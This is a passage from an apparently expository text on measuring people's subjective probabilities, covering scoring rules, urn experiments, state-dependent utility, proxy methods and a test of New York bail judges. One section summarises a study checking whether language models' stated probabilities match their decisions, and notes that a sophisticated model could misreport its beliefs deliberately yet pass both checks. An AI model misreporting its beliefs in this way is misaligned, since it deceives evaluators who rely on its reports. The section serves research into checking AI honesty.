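which is highest at r = q. However, mistakes cost very little. If the owner reports 0.10 instead of 0.02, the chance of winning only falls from 50.02 to 49.70 per cent.

### Quadratic scoring rules

A *scoring rule* pays for a reported probability according to what happens. The quadratic rule pays 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the river floods and 100 × (1 − r²) if it does not. For an owner who believes q, the average payment is

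$$100\left[1-q(1-r)^2-(1-q)r^2\right]=100\left[1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2\right].$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = q. A risk-neutral owner therefore does best by reporting q.

A risk-averse owner does not. Suppose the owner values a payment at its square root and believes q = 0.02:

| Report | Payment if flood | Payment if no flood | Average payment | Average square root |
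|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 98.00 | 9.800 |
| 0.02 | 3.96 | 99.96 | 98.04 | 9.838 |
| 0.057 | 11.08 | 99.68 | 97.90 | 9.851 |
| 0.10 | 19.00 | 99.00 | 97.40 | 9.838 |

This owner's best report is about 0.057. It pays 0.14 less on average than an honest report, but 7 more if the flood comes. An evaluator who treated the report as the owner's belief would place that belief above 0.05, the point at which the policy is worth its price.

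Paying in lottery tickets removes this effect. The payments in the table become percentage chances of winning one fixed prize, so a report of 0.02 gives a 3.96 per cent chance of the prize if the river floods and 99.96 per cent if it does not. Because the owner either wins the prize or does not, expected utility rises in a straight line with the overall chance of winning. That chance is highest, at 98.04 per cent, when the owner reports 0.02. The statistician Cedric Smith introduced this method in 1961, and economists now call it the *binarized scoring rule*.

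### What people report when they know the answer

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the lottery-ticket rule on probabilities they had given to the participants, who were University of Pittsburgh students. In each of ten rounds, a random draw picked a red or a blue urn. Participants read the chance of red, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 per cent, and then reported how likely red was. Their report affected their chance of winning $8, which was highest if they repeated the figure they had just read.

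Each version of the experiment had about 60 participants, who all learned that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for each report. A second group saw these chances and had a calculator for combining them, while a third saw no figures. The table gives the percentage of reports that differed from the known chance.

| Group | All rounds | Known chance of 50% | Other known chances | Other known chances, error towards 50% |
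|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 |
| Exact chances and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| No figures | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 |

So explaining the incentives made people less truthful. Another group saw no figures at first but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

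Participants probably report falsely because doing so barely lowers their overall chance of winning and makes their chances under the two colours more even. A participant who knows that red has a chance of 80 per cent can report 70. This lowers the chance of winning from 96 to 91 per cent if the urn is red, but raises it from 36 to 51 per cent if it is blue. The overall chance only drops from 84 to 83 per cent. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people these pairs of lotteries without mentioning beliefs, and most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who reported falsely, so risk aversion does not explain the result. The same was true when Danz and colleagues tested the older rule that pays in money, although economists had long blamed risk aversion for reports that moved towards the centre under that rule.

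*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This supports the original analysis but does not show that other people would behave the same way.

The bias can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people do sums and then estimate their chance of having come first in their group of four. Without the figures, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

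A belief as low as 0.02 is far from the centre, so an evaluator who explains the payments in detail will probably get a report that is too high. Leaving out the figures gave better data, but then the owner has to trust a payment rule without seeing how it works. Danz and colleagues suggest asking a less precise question when that is enough. For the flood, it may be enough to offer the owner a choice between 100 if the river floods and a lottery that pays 100 with a known chance of 0.05. An owner who takes the lottery believes the flood is less likely than 0.05, which would explain why they declined the policy.

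### Asking without changing the choice

Paying people to report their beliefs can also affect the choice the evaluator wants to explain. Pęski and Stewart describe a person who answers a multiple-choice question and then reports how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a quadratic rule pays up to 2 for the report. An honest person whose best answer has a 0.4 probability of being right expects 0.4 + 2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 1.92. The same person can get 2 for certain by choosing an obviously wrong answer and reporting a probability of 0.

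The random-draw method avoids the problem here, because its expected payment rises with the probability that the answer is right. If its maximum payment is also 2, the best answer earns 0.4 + (1 + 0.4²) = 1.56 on average, and the obviously wrong one earns 1.

Pęski and Stewart work out which questions an evaluator can pay for without this side effect. Suppose the agent has chosen act a, and the question asks for the expected value of some quantity X(a, s). The payment must make the true answer the only best report, and it must leave the best acts unchanged whatever the agent believes. This is always possible if

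$$X(a,s)=\gamma(a)\,[u(a,s)+d(s)]+\kappa(a),\qquad \gamma(a)\neq 0,$$

where u is the payoff from the original choice and d depends only on the state. One such question is how much the agent expects to earn. Another is how much more the agent would expect to earn by switching to whichever act turns out best. In many problems with several acts and states, though, no payment works for the question "How likely is it that you made the best choice?"

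An evaluator also cannot safely pay people to say how likely they are to score above some mark on a test. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test that asks the same question four times, with four possible answers. Giving a different answer each time guarantees a score of exactly one. Someone paid to say how likely they are to score at least one might do that, even if repeating their best answer would give a higher expected score.

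The question "How likely is a flood?" does not depend on what the owner chose, so an evaluator can always pay for an answer without distorting the choice. This result assumes that a random draw decides whether the person is paid for the choice or for the report, because someone paid for both can use one to hedge the other. An evaluator cannot arrange such a draw for a real house. A prize of 100 for a flood then acts as flood insurance, so the prize should be small compared with the possible damage.

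### Testing a language model's stated beliefs

It is hard to find a reward that is sure to matter to a language model, and nobody knows what utilities to assume for it. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make. It uses the test described earlier for homeowners. Among cases with the same stated probability, the model's action should carry no further information about the true outcome.

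The study covered GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. Of the four medical tasks, two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's probability models of children with a fever and children who would not stop crying. For each task, the researchers sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that one answer could not influence the other. For the decision, the language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

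All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true outcome from the stated probability alone, and then from both the probability and the action. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 to 6 per cent for the other models. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average was uncertain enough that the true improvement could have been zero. The heart disease task had the largest reduction, at 16 per cent.

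A second test checked whether the models' choices moved consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were compatible with choices that moved in one direction but stayed level in places. Llama's choices on the fever task failed the test. So the stated probabilities help predict what the stronger models will do, but they leave out some of what the models act on.

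A model can fail the first test just because it rounds its probabilities, so failure does not show that it is misreporting deliberately. If its beliefs for two patients are 0.46 and 0.54 but it states 0.5 for both, its decisions can reflect a difference that its reports omit. Passing is also limited evidence of honest reporting. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated model could misreport deliberately and still pass both tests.

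### Signs of a failed measurement

The most direct check is to measure a belief when the right answer is known, as in the urn experiment. An evaluator can tell the owner that a lottery ticket has a 0.02 chance of winning, then ask how likely it is to win, using the same payment rule as for the flood. The owner with square-root utility would report 0.057 under the money rule, so the evaluator would know not to trust a report of 0.057 for the flood.

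The evaluator can also ask about parts of an event. Suppose this owner believes that a shallow flood and a deep flood each have probability 0.01. Under the money rule, the owner would report about 0.036 for each. These reports add up to about 0.073, but the report for any flood is 0.057. Asking only about "flood" and "no flood" would miss this mismatch, because those reports, 0.057 and 0.943, add up to 1. That check is more useful for matching probabilities, because if they add up to less than 1, the owner may dislike betting on unknown chances, a preference that expected utility does not allow.

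The evaluator can test P4 by changing the prize. If the owner's matching probability is 0.02 for a prize of 100 and 0.03 for a prize of 200, the evaluator has not measured a single belief. The evaluator should also compare the report with the original decision. If an owner reports 0.057 but declines full cover at a price of 5, either the report is not the owner's belief or something else, such as a shortage of cash, led the owner to decline.

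If the prize is worth twice as much to an owner after a flood, the owner would pass the checks on known chances, parts of events and prize sizes, but their matching probability would be 0.039 even though their belief is 0.02.

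## Telling a mistaken belief from an unusual preference

If money is worth more to an owner after a flood, the probability of a flood inferred from the owner's bets will be higher than the owner believes. Choices can also understate the owner's belief. An owner can agree with the evaluator about the probability of a flood and still choose as though it were far lower. An evaluator who relies only on the choices will then try to correct a belief that isn't mistaken.

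### Two owners who make the same choices

Suppose Nora and Tom own identical houses and are both risk-neutral. Nora believes the probability of a flood is 0.02, and she would bear the whole loss of 100. Tom believes the probability is 0.10, but he expects the government to pay for 80 per cent of any uninsured damage. Without a policy, Nora expects to lose 0.02 × 100 = 2 and Tom expects to lose 0.10 × 20 = 2. Both decline full cover at 5, and both would buy it at 1.50. They also agree about partial cover, since each expects to save 1 by insuring half the loss. If the reference probability is 0.10, only Nora's belief differs from it.

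A bet could still distinguish these two. Suppose someone offers each of them 100 if the river floods, and the government ignores such winnings when it calculates aid. The offer is worth 2 to Nora and 10 to Tom. But a bet might not distinguish them if Tom expects no aid and instead cares less about money after a flood, because he would value the winnings less too.

To see why, write $u_s(x)$ for the utility of outcome x in state s. The agent values an act f at

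$$V(f)=\sum_s q(s)\,u_s(f(s)).$$

Take any other belief q′ that gives every state a positive probability, and define new utilities

$$u'_s=\frac{q(s)}{q'(s)}\,u_s.$$

Then $q'(s)u'_s=q(s)u_s$ in every state, so every act keeps its value. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a more general version that also allows adding a constant to each state's utility and multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number. These changes alter the acts' values but preserve their ranking.

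Here is the calculation for Nora and for a Tom who cares less about money after a flood:

| State | Nora's belief | Nora's utility of x | Tom's belief | Tom's utility of x | Belief × utility, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.02 | x | 0.10 | 0.2x | 0.02x |
| No flood | 0.98 | x | 0.90 | 1.089x | 0.98x |

Tom's belief in a flood is five times Nora's, but his utility in that state is a fifth of hers. Because his probabilities must add up to 1, his belief in a dry year is 0.90 rather than her 0.98, and his utility there is higher than hers by a factor of 0.98/0.90. Nora and Tom therefore make the same choice from every set of acts, and both have a matching probability of 0.02. Paying them in lottery tickets does not reveal the difference in their beliefs, because the prize is also worth less to Tom after a flood.

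When both the belief and the utilities are unknown, a refusal allows very few predictions. Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, identifies them for a risk-averse person. Suppose an owner turns down a bet that pays 100 if the river floods and costs 5 if it does not. The evaluator can be sure of a refusal only for other bets on the flood that risk at least 5 and pay no more than 20 times the amount at risk. So the owner would also refuse to risk 10 to win 200, but might risk 2.50 to win 50.

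### Aumann's letter to Savage

Savage's theorem gives a unique belief only if an outcome has the same utility in every state. Robert Aumann questioned this condition in a letter to Savage in 1971, and the economist Jacques Drèze published their exchange in 1987.

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) develops Aumann's example. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, and she wants his honest opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. If he would enjoy money less without her, he will prefer to win it if she lives, and his bets will make him look more optimistic than he is.

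Savage replied that Aumann's description of the outcomes was incomplete. Having $50 and a living wife is a different outcome from having $50 as a widower, so the two can have different utilities without any utility depending on the state. He admitted the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Baccelli has two objections to redescribing the outcomes. First, Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states, and after the redescription many of these are impossible. Mr Smith would have to rank an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. In the flood problem, the owner would have to say how good it would be to have a dry house during a flood. Second, under the redescription no agent's utility can depend on the state. But Savage's third and fourth postulates were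 supposed to be conditions that a real person might violate, and economists who study health insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on health.

### Four reactions to the same loss

Baccelli distinguishes four ways in which utility can depend on the state, using four reactions that Mr Smith might have to his wife's death. In all of them, $x is worth x to him if she lives.

| Reaction | Value of $x if she dies | His belief that she will die | What his bets suggest about her death |
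|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | It depends on the size of the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | Probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | Probability 1/3 |

The cautious husband becomes more risk-averse if his wife dies. He can bet either on her death or on another event, which has probability 0.10 and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10. For a prize of $9, they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.10 × 9 = 0.9. His preference between the bets changes with the prize, which violates P4. The ascetic husband would give up worldly things if his wife died, and would then rather not have the money. A $1 bet on her death is worth −1/3 to him, less than a bet on an impossible event, which is worth 0. He violates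 P3 but not P4.

An evaluator who varies the prizes and events will detect a problem with both of these men, but not with the devastated and downhearted husbands, whose bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Baccelli concludes that choices alone support only one firm inference about belief: if an agent cares what he gets when an event happens, he gives that event a positive probability. His choices alone do not show that he thinks one event more likely than another.

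### Asking about choices nobody can make

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking the agent about states and outcomes together. The evaluator starts with ordinary choices, which reveal the product of belief and utility in each state. For both Nora and Tom, a unit of money has a weight of 0.02 in a flood and 0.98 in a dry year.

The evaluator then asks for *hypothetical preferences*. The agent ranks lotteries over pairs such as "100 and a flood" and "0 and no flood", and the evaluator states the chance of each pair. The agent's own opinion of the river plays no part, because the lottery already says how likely a flood is. The answers therefore reveal the utilities. Told to suppose that a flood has an even chance, Tom would find 100 more in a flood exactly as good as 18.4 more in a dry year. Dividing the weights by the utilities gives his odds of a flood:

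$$\frac{0.02/0.98}{0.184}\approx\frac{1}{9},$$

so his belief is 0.10. Nora values money equally in both states, so the same calculation gives her 0.02.

The method assumes that the agent ranks outcomes within a state the same way in both kinds of question. It also requires comparisons between lotteries that give a flood different chances. At the extreme, Tom has to compare the certainty of "100 and a flood" with the certainty of "0 and no flood". Nobody could face that choice, so his answer has no consequences and the evaluator has to take his word for it. Even then, the method cannot recover the probability that the devastated husband assigns to his wife's survival. It can only establish that his indifference comes from grief and not from certainty that she will live.

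Baccelli claims that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the agent cannot influence the events. The argument is convincing for the devastated and downhearted husbands, because different beliefs lead to identical choices and more choices of the same kind cannot help. Even the usual assumption that utility does not depend on the state amounts to saying that the agent is indifferent between "100 and a flood" and "100 and no flood", which no choice can test. For the cautious and ascetic husbands, his claim is closer to a conjecture. He imagines someone whose utility for money is x in one event, −x in another, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth, and knows of no theorem that could recover this person's beliefs from choices.

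### Letting the agent change the odds

In 1961 Drèze dropped the assumption that an agent's acts do not affect how likely the states are. People who can make a state more or less likely reveal how much they care about it by how hard they try to change its likelihood. In 2011 Karni developed versions of this idea that describe the agent's actions explicitly.

In the flood example, suppose a barrier would lower the chance of a flood by 0.01, and both owners know this. The evaluator asks each owner what they would pay for the barrier, then promises them 100 if a flood comes and asks again. The promise makes a flood less bad, so the barrier is worth less. For Nora, its value drops by 0.01 × 100 = 1. For Tom, who values 100 after a flood at only 20, it drops by about 0.2. The evaluator already knows from their ordinary bets that each owner's belief times the utility of one unit of money in a flood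 is 0.02. Dividing this by 1 gives Nora's belief of 0.02, and dividing it by 0.2 gives Tom's belief of 0.10.

This calculation depends on knowing how much the owners think the barrier lowers the chance of a flood. If Tom thought it lowered the chance by only 0.005, the evaluator would infer a belief of 0.20. The agent's influence can also make ordinary bets a poor guide to belief. In Drèze's example, an archer can win $100 by missing a target. The archer can miss on purpose, so we learn little about the archer's skill from seeing the bet accepted. Many agents also have no influence over the event. Mr Smith cannot affect his wife's operation, and nobody can affect an event that has already happened.

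Other proposals need more money or more data. Karni, and later Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni, showed that if the utility in each state is bounded, the probabilities inferred from a person's bets approach the person's true belief as the prizes grow without limit. As Tsakas points out, the evaluator then has to pay enormous prizes or ask about imaginary ones. Jay Lu's method uses how a person's choices vary over many independent signals, so it does not suit a single event such as one patient's recovery.

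### Betting on something the agent does not care about

Tsakas's own method uses ordinary bets, but on a different question. A neurological illness has left a man paralysed, and the evaluator wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. Suppose that her belief is 0.10 and that an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Her bets on his recovery would therefore suggest a probability of

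$$\frac{81\times 0.10}{81\times 0.10+1\times 0.90}=0.90.$$

To avoid this, the evaluator introduces a *proxy*, a second uncertain fact that is related to his recovery but does not matter to her once she knows whether he has recovered. Here the proxy is whether he received a new drug or a placebo.

1. The evaluator tells the wife that her husband is in a drug trial and has a 0.50 chance of getting the drug. She does not learn which treatment he gets.
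2. The evaluator offers her bets on "he got the drug" that count only if he recovers. All the prizes then arrive in the same state, so the factor of 81 applies to both sides of every comparison and cancels out. Her matching probability is 0.80.
3. She considers the same bets again, but now they count only if he stays paralysed. Her matching probability is 0.40.
4. Let x be her probability that he recovers, given that he is in the trial. Her two answers must average to the known chance of getting the drug, so 0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50, and x = 0.25.
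5. By Bayes's theorem, her probability that he recovers if he got the placebo is 0.20 × 0.25/0.50 = 0.10. The placebo does nothing, so this is also what she would have believed without the trial.

The method requires that the wife believes the stated chance of 0.50, updates by Bayes's theorem and thinks the drug affects recovery. She must also have no other reason to care about the treatment. For example, the drug must not have side effects that would trouble her even if her husband recovered. The husband must not know about the trial, because hope might affect his health.

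Tsakas compares the proxy to an *instrumental variable* in statistics, which lets a researcher replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is much more believable that the wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, given his health, than that she doesn't care about his health. But this is still an assumption that her bets cannot confirm. A weaker form of Baccelli's conclusion therefore still holds, in which the evaluator has to know something about the agent's preferences from a source other than the agent's choices.

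An evaluator can usually find a proxy. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that the doctor has a 50 per cent chance of being a charlatan. For the flood, the town could toss a coin to decide whether to raise the dike this year and keep the result secret. Suppose the owner believes that a flood has probability 0.02 with the old dike and 0.005 with a raised one. The owner's probability that the town left the dike alone is then 0.80 given a flood and 0.496 given no flood. The evaluator can calculate the owner's 0.02 from these two answers.

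With such a rare event, however, small reporting errors greatly change the calculated belief. If the owner reports 0.49 instead of 0.496, the calculated belief is 0.052, high enough to make the policy worth buying, and if the owner rounds to 0.50, it is 0. In the urn experiment, people often misreported even a probability they had just read. The proxy method is therefore better suited to events with moderate probabilities.

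### Whether there is a belief to find

Some theorists reply, much as behaviourists do, that this effort is unnecessary because the belief is only a *parameter*, a number in the formula that represents the agent's choices. Assuming the same utility in every state is a convenient way to fix that number. The number may differ from what the agent really thinks, but the formula predicts choices among acts equally well. One can even use the product of belief and utility in each state without separating the two. Baccelli accepts that these products are enough for many predictions in economics.

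Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's belief for a purpose other than predicting that person's choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices, for example, wants to know about the prices rather than whether the expert will buy a house. Baccelli gives the example of a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter afterwards. The expert's bets would mislead anyone who used them as a forecast. Research on wishful thinking has the same difficulty, because someone who bets on the result they hope for may be overconfident or may just value money more if that result happens.

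The parameter view creates a problem for an evaluator who wants to speak of a mismatch. If the belief is just a parameter, 0.02 and 0.10 describe Tom's choices equally well, and he has a mismatch with p = 0.10 only under the first description. The evaluator can settle on 0.02 by convention, but then the mismatch comes from the convention and is no reason to criticize Tom.

### Bail judges in New York

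An evaluator who studies past decisions usually cannot offer new bets, but may be able to compare many decisions by one person. Suppose a landlord has two similar houses and can insure either for 5. The landlord insures the house with a flood probability of 0.04 but not the one with a probability of 0.12. However much or little the landlord cares about money after a flood, this attitude cannot explain insuring only the safer house, as long as it is the same for both. The argument relies on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some feature of a case affects how likely the outcome is but not how much the decision-maker cares about it.

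Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, turns this idea into a statistical test and applies it to New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Under the city's rules, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who releases high-risk defendants may be underestimating that risk. But the judge may instead have a strong preference against detention, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the file. The test checks whether the judge could have made the same decisions with accurate beliefs, some preference of a certain kind, and any private information.

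In the model, a judge can err by releasing someone who then fails to appear or by detaining someone who would have appeared, and each error has its own loss. A judge who minimizes expected loss releases defendants whose risk of failing to appear is below a threshold and detains those above it. The threshold can depend on a few characteristics, such as race and age, which allows for a prejudiced judge, but not on anything else in the file, such as the defendant's previous record.

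Among defendants of the same race and age, then, everyone the judge releases should be below the threshold and everyone the judge detains should be above it. Suppose that one group of released defendants fails to appear 40 per cent of the time, while a group of detained defendants would have failed at most 25 per cent of the time. The threshold would have to be at least 0.40 and at most 0.25, which is impossible. Private information cannot explain this pattern, because it would only help the judge sort people correctly around the threshold. In general, a judge passes if, for every combination $x_0$ of the characteristics that may affect the threshold,

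$$\max_{x_1}\,\mu_1(x_0,x_1)\;\le\;\min_{x_1}\,\bar\mu_0(x_0,x_1).$$

Here $x_1$ stands for the other characteristics, $\mu_1$ is the failure rate among released defendants, and $\bar\mu_0$ is the highest possible failure rate among detained ones.

Nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court, so Rambachan puts an upper limit on the share who would have failed to appear. The city assigns judges to cases almost at random within each court and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 per cent of defendants, and 18 per cent of all the defendants this judge sees are released and fail to appear. Even if the 10 per cent who are detained would all have failed, the total would be 28 per cent, and the same limit applies to a strict judge's defendants. If the strict judge releases 70 per cent, and 10 per cent of all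 the defendants this judge sees are released and fail to appear, then those detained who would have failed are at most 18 per cent of the total, or 60 per cent of the people this judge detains.

The test needs both the exclusion restriction and an informative upper limit on the failure rate among detained defendants. If every characteristic can affect the threshold, a judge's decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs as long as the detained defendants in each group could, given the data, be at least as risky as the released ones. If the failure rate among detained defendants could be anything up to 100 per cent, every judge would pass the test.

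The working-paper version, Rambachan (2022), describes the data and results in full. The records cover 1,460,462 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, and the main sample has 569,256 cases and 265 judges. The test covers the 25 judges with the most cases, who each decided at least 5,000. The average combination of recorded characteristics has only about four cases, so Rambachan trained a model on other judges' decisions to predict the risk of failing to appear, and sorted defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. The test compares released defendants from the riskier half with detained defendants from the safer half.

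| Characteristics that may affect the threshold | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction keeps the chance of wrongly failing even one judge at 5 per cent. On the most lenient of these results, 5 of the 25 judges made decisions that no threshold based on race and age could explain if their beliefs were accurate. The figure of 32 per cent is surprising, because letting the threshold depend on more characteristics should make the test easier to pass. The likely reason is that Rambachan predicted risk and formed the ten groups separately for each combination of race and charge, which can make the test better at detecting errors.

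If the exclusion restriction is right, the data also show that these judges err by responding too little to the differences between low-risk and high-risk defendants. For example, a judge with this bias might treat groups with failure rates of 80 and 20 per cent as though the rates were 67 and 33 per cent.

A judge with accurate beliefs can still fail the test, because the exclusion restriction may be false. For example, the judge may be reluctant to jail people with no previous convictions, whatever their risk of failing to appear, because a first stay in jail does them more harm. Rambachan found similar results after counting new arrests as well as failures to appear, so concern about new crimes is not a good explanation for the failures. The judges may still care about something else in the file.

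The distinction affects what a city should do about such judges. Rambachan estimates that letting an algorithm make only the decisions at the extremes of predicted risk, where these judges make their mistakes, would do no worse than the judges and could improve the worst-case result by up to 20 per cent. Letting it make all of their decisions could worsen the worst-case result by up to 25 per cent. Those estimates count only failures to appear and detentions. If a judge was sparing first offenders on purpose, the algorithm would override that preference, and the estimated gain would leave out the harm the judge was trying to avoid.

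## Axioms that tie a preference to a given probability

So far, the evaluator has looked for the agent's belief q first and then compared it with p. One can also start from p and ask which choices an agent must make if q equals p. A regulator who tells a bank which probabilities to use needs this second approach to check whether the bank's decisions follow them.

Savage's postulates don't refer to a particular probability, so they allow any q that is fine enough. Each axiom below refers to p and, under certain assumptions, implies that an expected-utility maximizer has q = p. These assumptions always include money being worth the same in every state. Without that, people with different beliefs can make identical choices, as Nora and Tom did.

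### Betting on the likelier event

Under the first axiom, if p(A) ≥ p(B), the agent likes winning a prize if A happens at least as much as winning the same prize if B happens. For an agent who maximizes expected utility, this means that q(A) ≥ q(B) whenever p(A) ≥ p(B).

The axiom mentions only the order of the two probabilities, but it fixes the numbers as well if p is atomless:

1. Split the states into n events that each have probability 1/n under p. Any two of them are equally likely under p, so the agent must find a bet on either one as good as a bet on the other. The agent therefore gives all n events the same belief, which has to be 1/n.
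2. Any k of these events together have probability k/n under both p and q.
3. Take any event A, and choose k so that p(A) lies between k/n and (k+1)/n. Under p, A is at least as likely as k of the small events together and no likelier than k + 1 of them. By the axiom, q(A) also lies between k/n and (k+1)/n.
4. So p(A) and q(A) differ by at most 1/n. Since n can be as large as we like, they are equal.

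The argument fails when there are too few events to compare. With two states, p = (2/3, 1/3) and q = (0.9, 0.1) both make the first state more likely than the second, and there are no other bets that they would rank differently. An agent with this q, or with any belief above one half in the first state, therefore always bets as if their belief were p. The flood problem has the same weakness, because 0.02 and 0.10 both make a flood less likely than a dry year.

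An evaluator can solve this by adding coin tosses to the states. Four heads in a row have probability 1/16 = 0.0625. Someone who follows p = 0.10 would rather bet on the flood than on four heads, while the owner, who believes the flood has probability 0.02, would rather bet on four heads. Three tosses are too few because three heads have probability 0.125, so both people prefer that bet to the flood, and no other pair of bets on the flood and three tosses separates them either.

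### Acts with the same distribution

An agent is *law-invariant* under p if they give equal value to any two acts whose outcomes have the same distribution under p. ("Law" here means distribution.) For example, if p assigns probability 0.10 both to a flood and to rolling a 1 on a ten-sided die, the agent is indifferent between a bet that pays 100 if there is a flood and one that pays 100 if the die shows a 1.

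For expected utility and an atomless p, this second axiom also implies q = p. Bets on equally likely events have the same distribution, so if n equally likely events partition the state space, the agent must assign each a belief of 1/n. Any event with p = k/n must then have q = k/n. An event whose probability lies between k/n and (k+1)/n contains an event of probability k/n and is contained in one of probability (k+1)/n, so its q lies between the same limits, however large n is.

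Law invariance does not restrict an owner's preferences in the flood problem, which has only two states, because two acts have the same distribution under p = (0.10, 0.90) only if they are the same act. If p were 1/2 for each state, swapping an act's two outcomes would leave its distribution unchanged, and the axiom would require q = 1/2.

Law invariance remains useful when the agent does not maximize expected utility. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer 1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) under expected utility, and the second implies the reverse inequality. Nobody disputes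 the chances, so a mistaken belief cannot explain these choices.

Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, derived an agent's probabilities without assuming expected utility. They dropped Savage's sure-thing principle and strengthened his axiom P4. The stronger axiom applies when an agent must assign the better of two prizes to one of two mutually exclusive events and the worse prize to the other. It requires that the agent's choice not depend on what the prizes are or on what the act pays if neither event happens.

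The resulting agent is *probabilistically sophisticated*. Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* describes such an agent as working in two stages. The agent first uses their own probabilities to turn each act into a lottery, then ranks the lotteries, not necessarily by expected utility. This makes the agent law-invariant under their own probability q. Law invariance under p also requires the agent to use the evaluator's probability p in the first stage.

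### Accepting p and weighting it

In *rank-dependent utility*, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, the agent accepts p but does not average with it directly. List an act's outcomes from the best, $x_1$, to the worst, $x_m$, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$. The value of the act is

$$V(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[T(p_1+\dots+p_i)-T(p_1+\dots+p_{i-1})\right]u(x_i),$$

where the *weighting function* T rises from T(0) = 0 to T(1) = 1, and the second term in the bracket is 0 for the best outcome. If T(r) = r, this is expected utility. The value depends only on the act's distribution under p, so the agent is law-invariant for any T. Because T is increasing, the agent also satisfies the first axiom.

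Allais's two choices are consistent with this formula if, for example, T(r) = r² and the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The first lottery is then worth 0.01 × 2 + 0.9701 × 1 = 0.9901, less than 1 million for certain, which is worth 1. A 10 per cent chance of 5 million is worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, more than an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, which is worth 0.0121.

In 1987 Menahem Yaari studied the case where utility is linear in money and only T can be curved. According to Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, he did so because a person's attitude to wealth completely determines their attitude to risk under expected utility, and he considered these two different things.

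Yaari's version lets us compare four owners who differ only in q and T. The second owner below has an *S-shaped* weighting function, which gives too little weight to unlikely extremes. This owner's function is $T(r)=r^a/(r^a+(1-r)^a)$ with a ≈ 1.77, so T(0.10) = 0.02 and T(0.90) = 0.98.

| Owner | Belief | Most they pay for full cover | Most they pay for 100 if it floods | Most they pay for a known 0.10 chance of 100 | Matching probability |
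|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief, T(r) = r | 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.02 |
| S-shaped T | 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| T(r) = r² | 0.10 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| T(r) = r | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |

Matching probabilities distinguish the first two owners, but what they pay for insurance or for bets on the flood does not. This is because the owner with the S-shaped T treats the flood like a lottery ticket with a known 0.10 chance of winning. The owner with T(r) = r² accepts p throughout, but appears to believe the flood has probability 0.19 when buying insurance and 0.01 when betting.

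The owner with the S-shaped T has no mismatch but still declines a policy priced at 5, and so loses 5 by the evaluator's calculation. In *Betting under Common Beliefs*, Beißner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026) treat such weighting as self-inflicted harm and study a planner who pays for statistical education to bring T closer to a straight line. Calling the weighting harmful is a judgement about T, because someone might understand the chances perfectly and still want to weight them.

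### Feeling lucky

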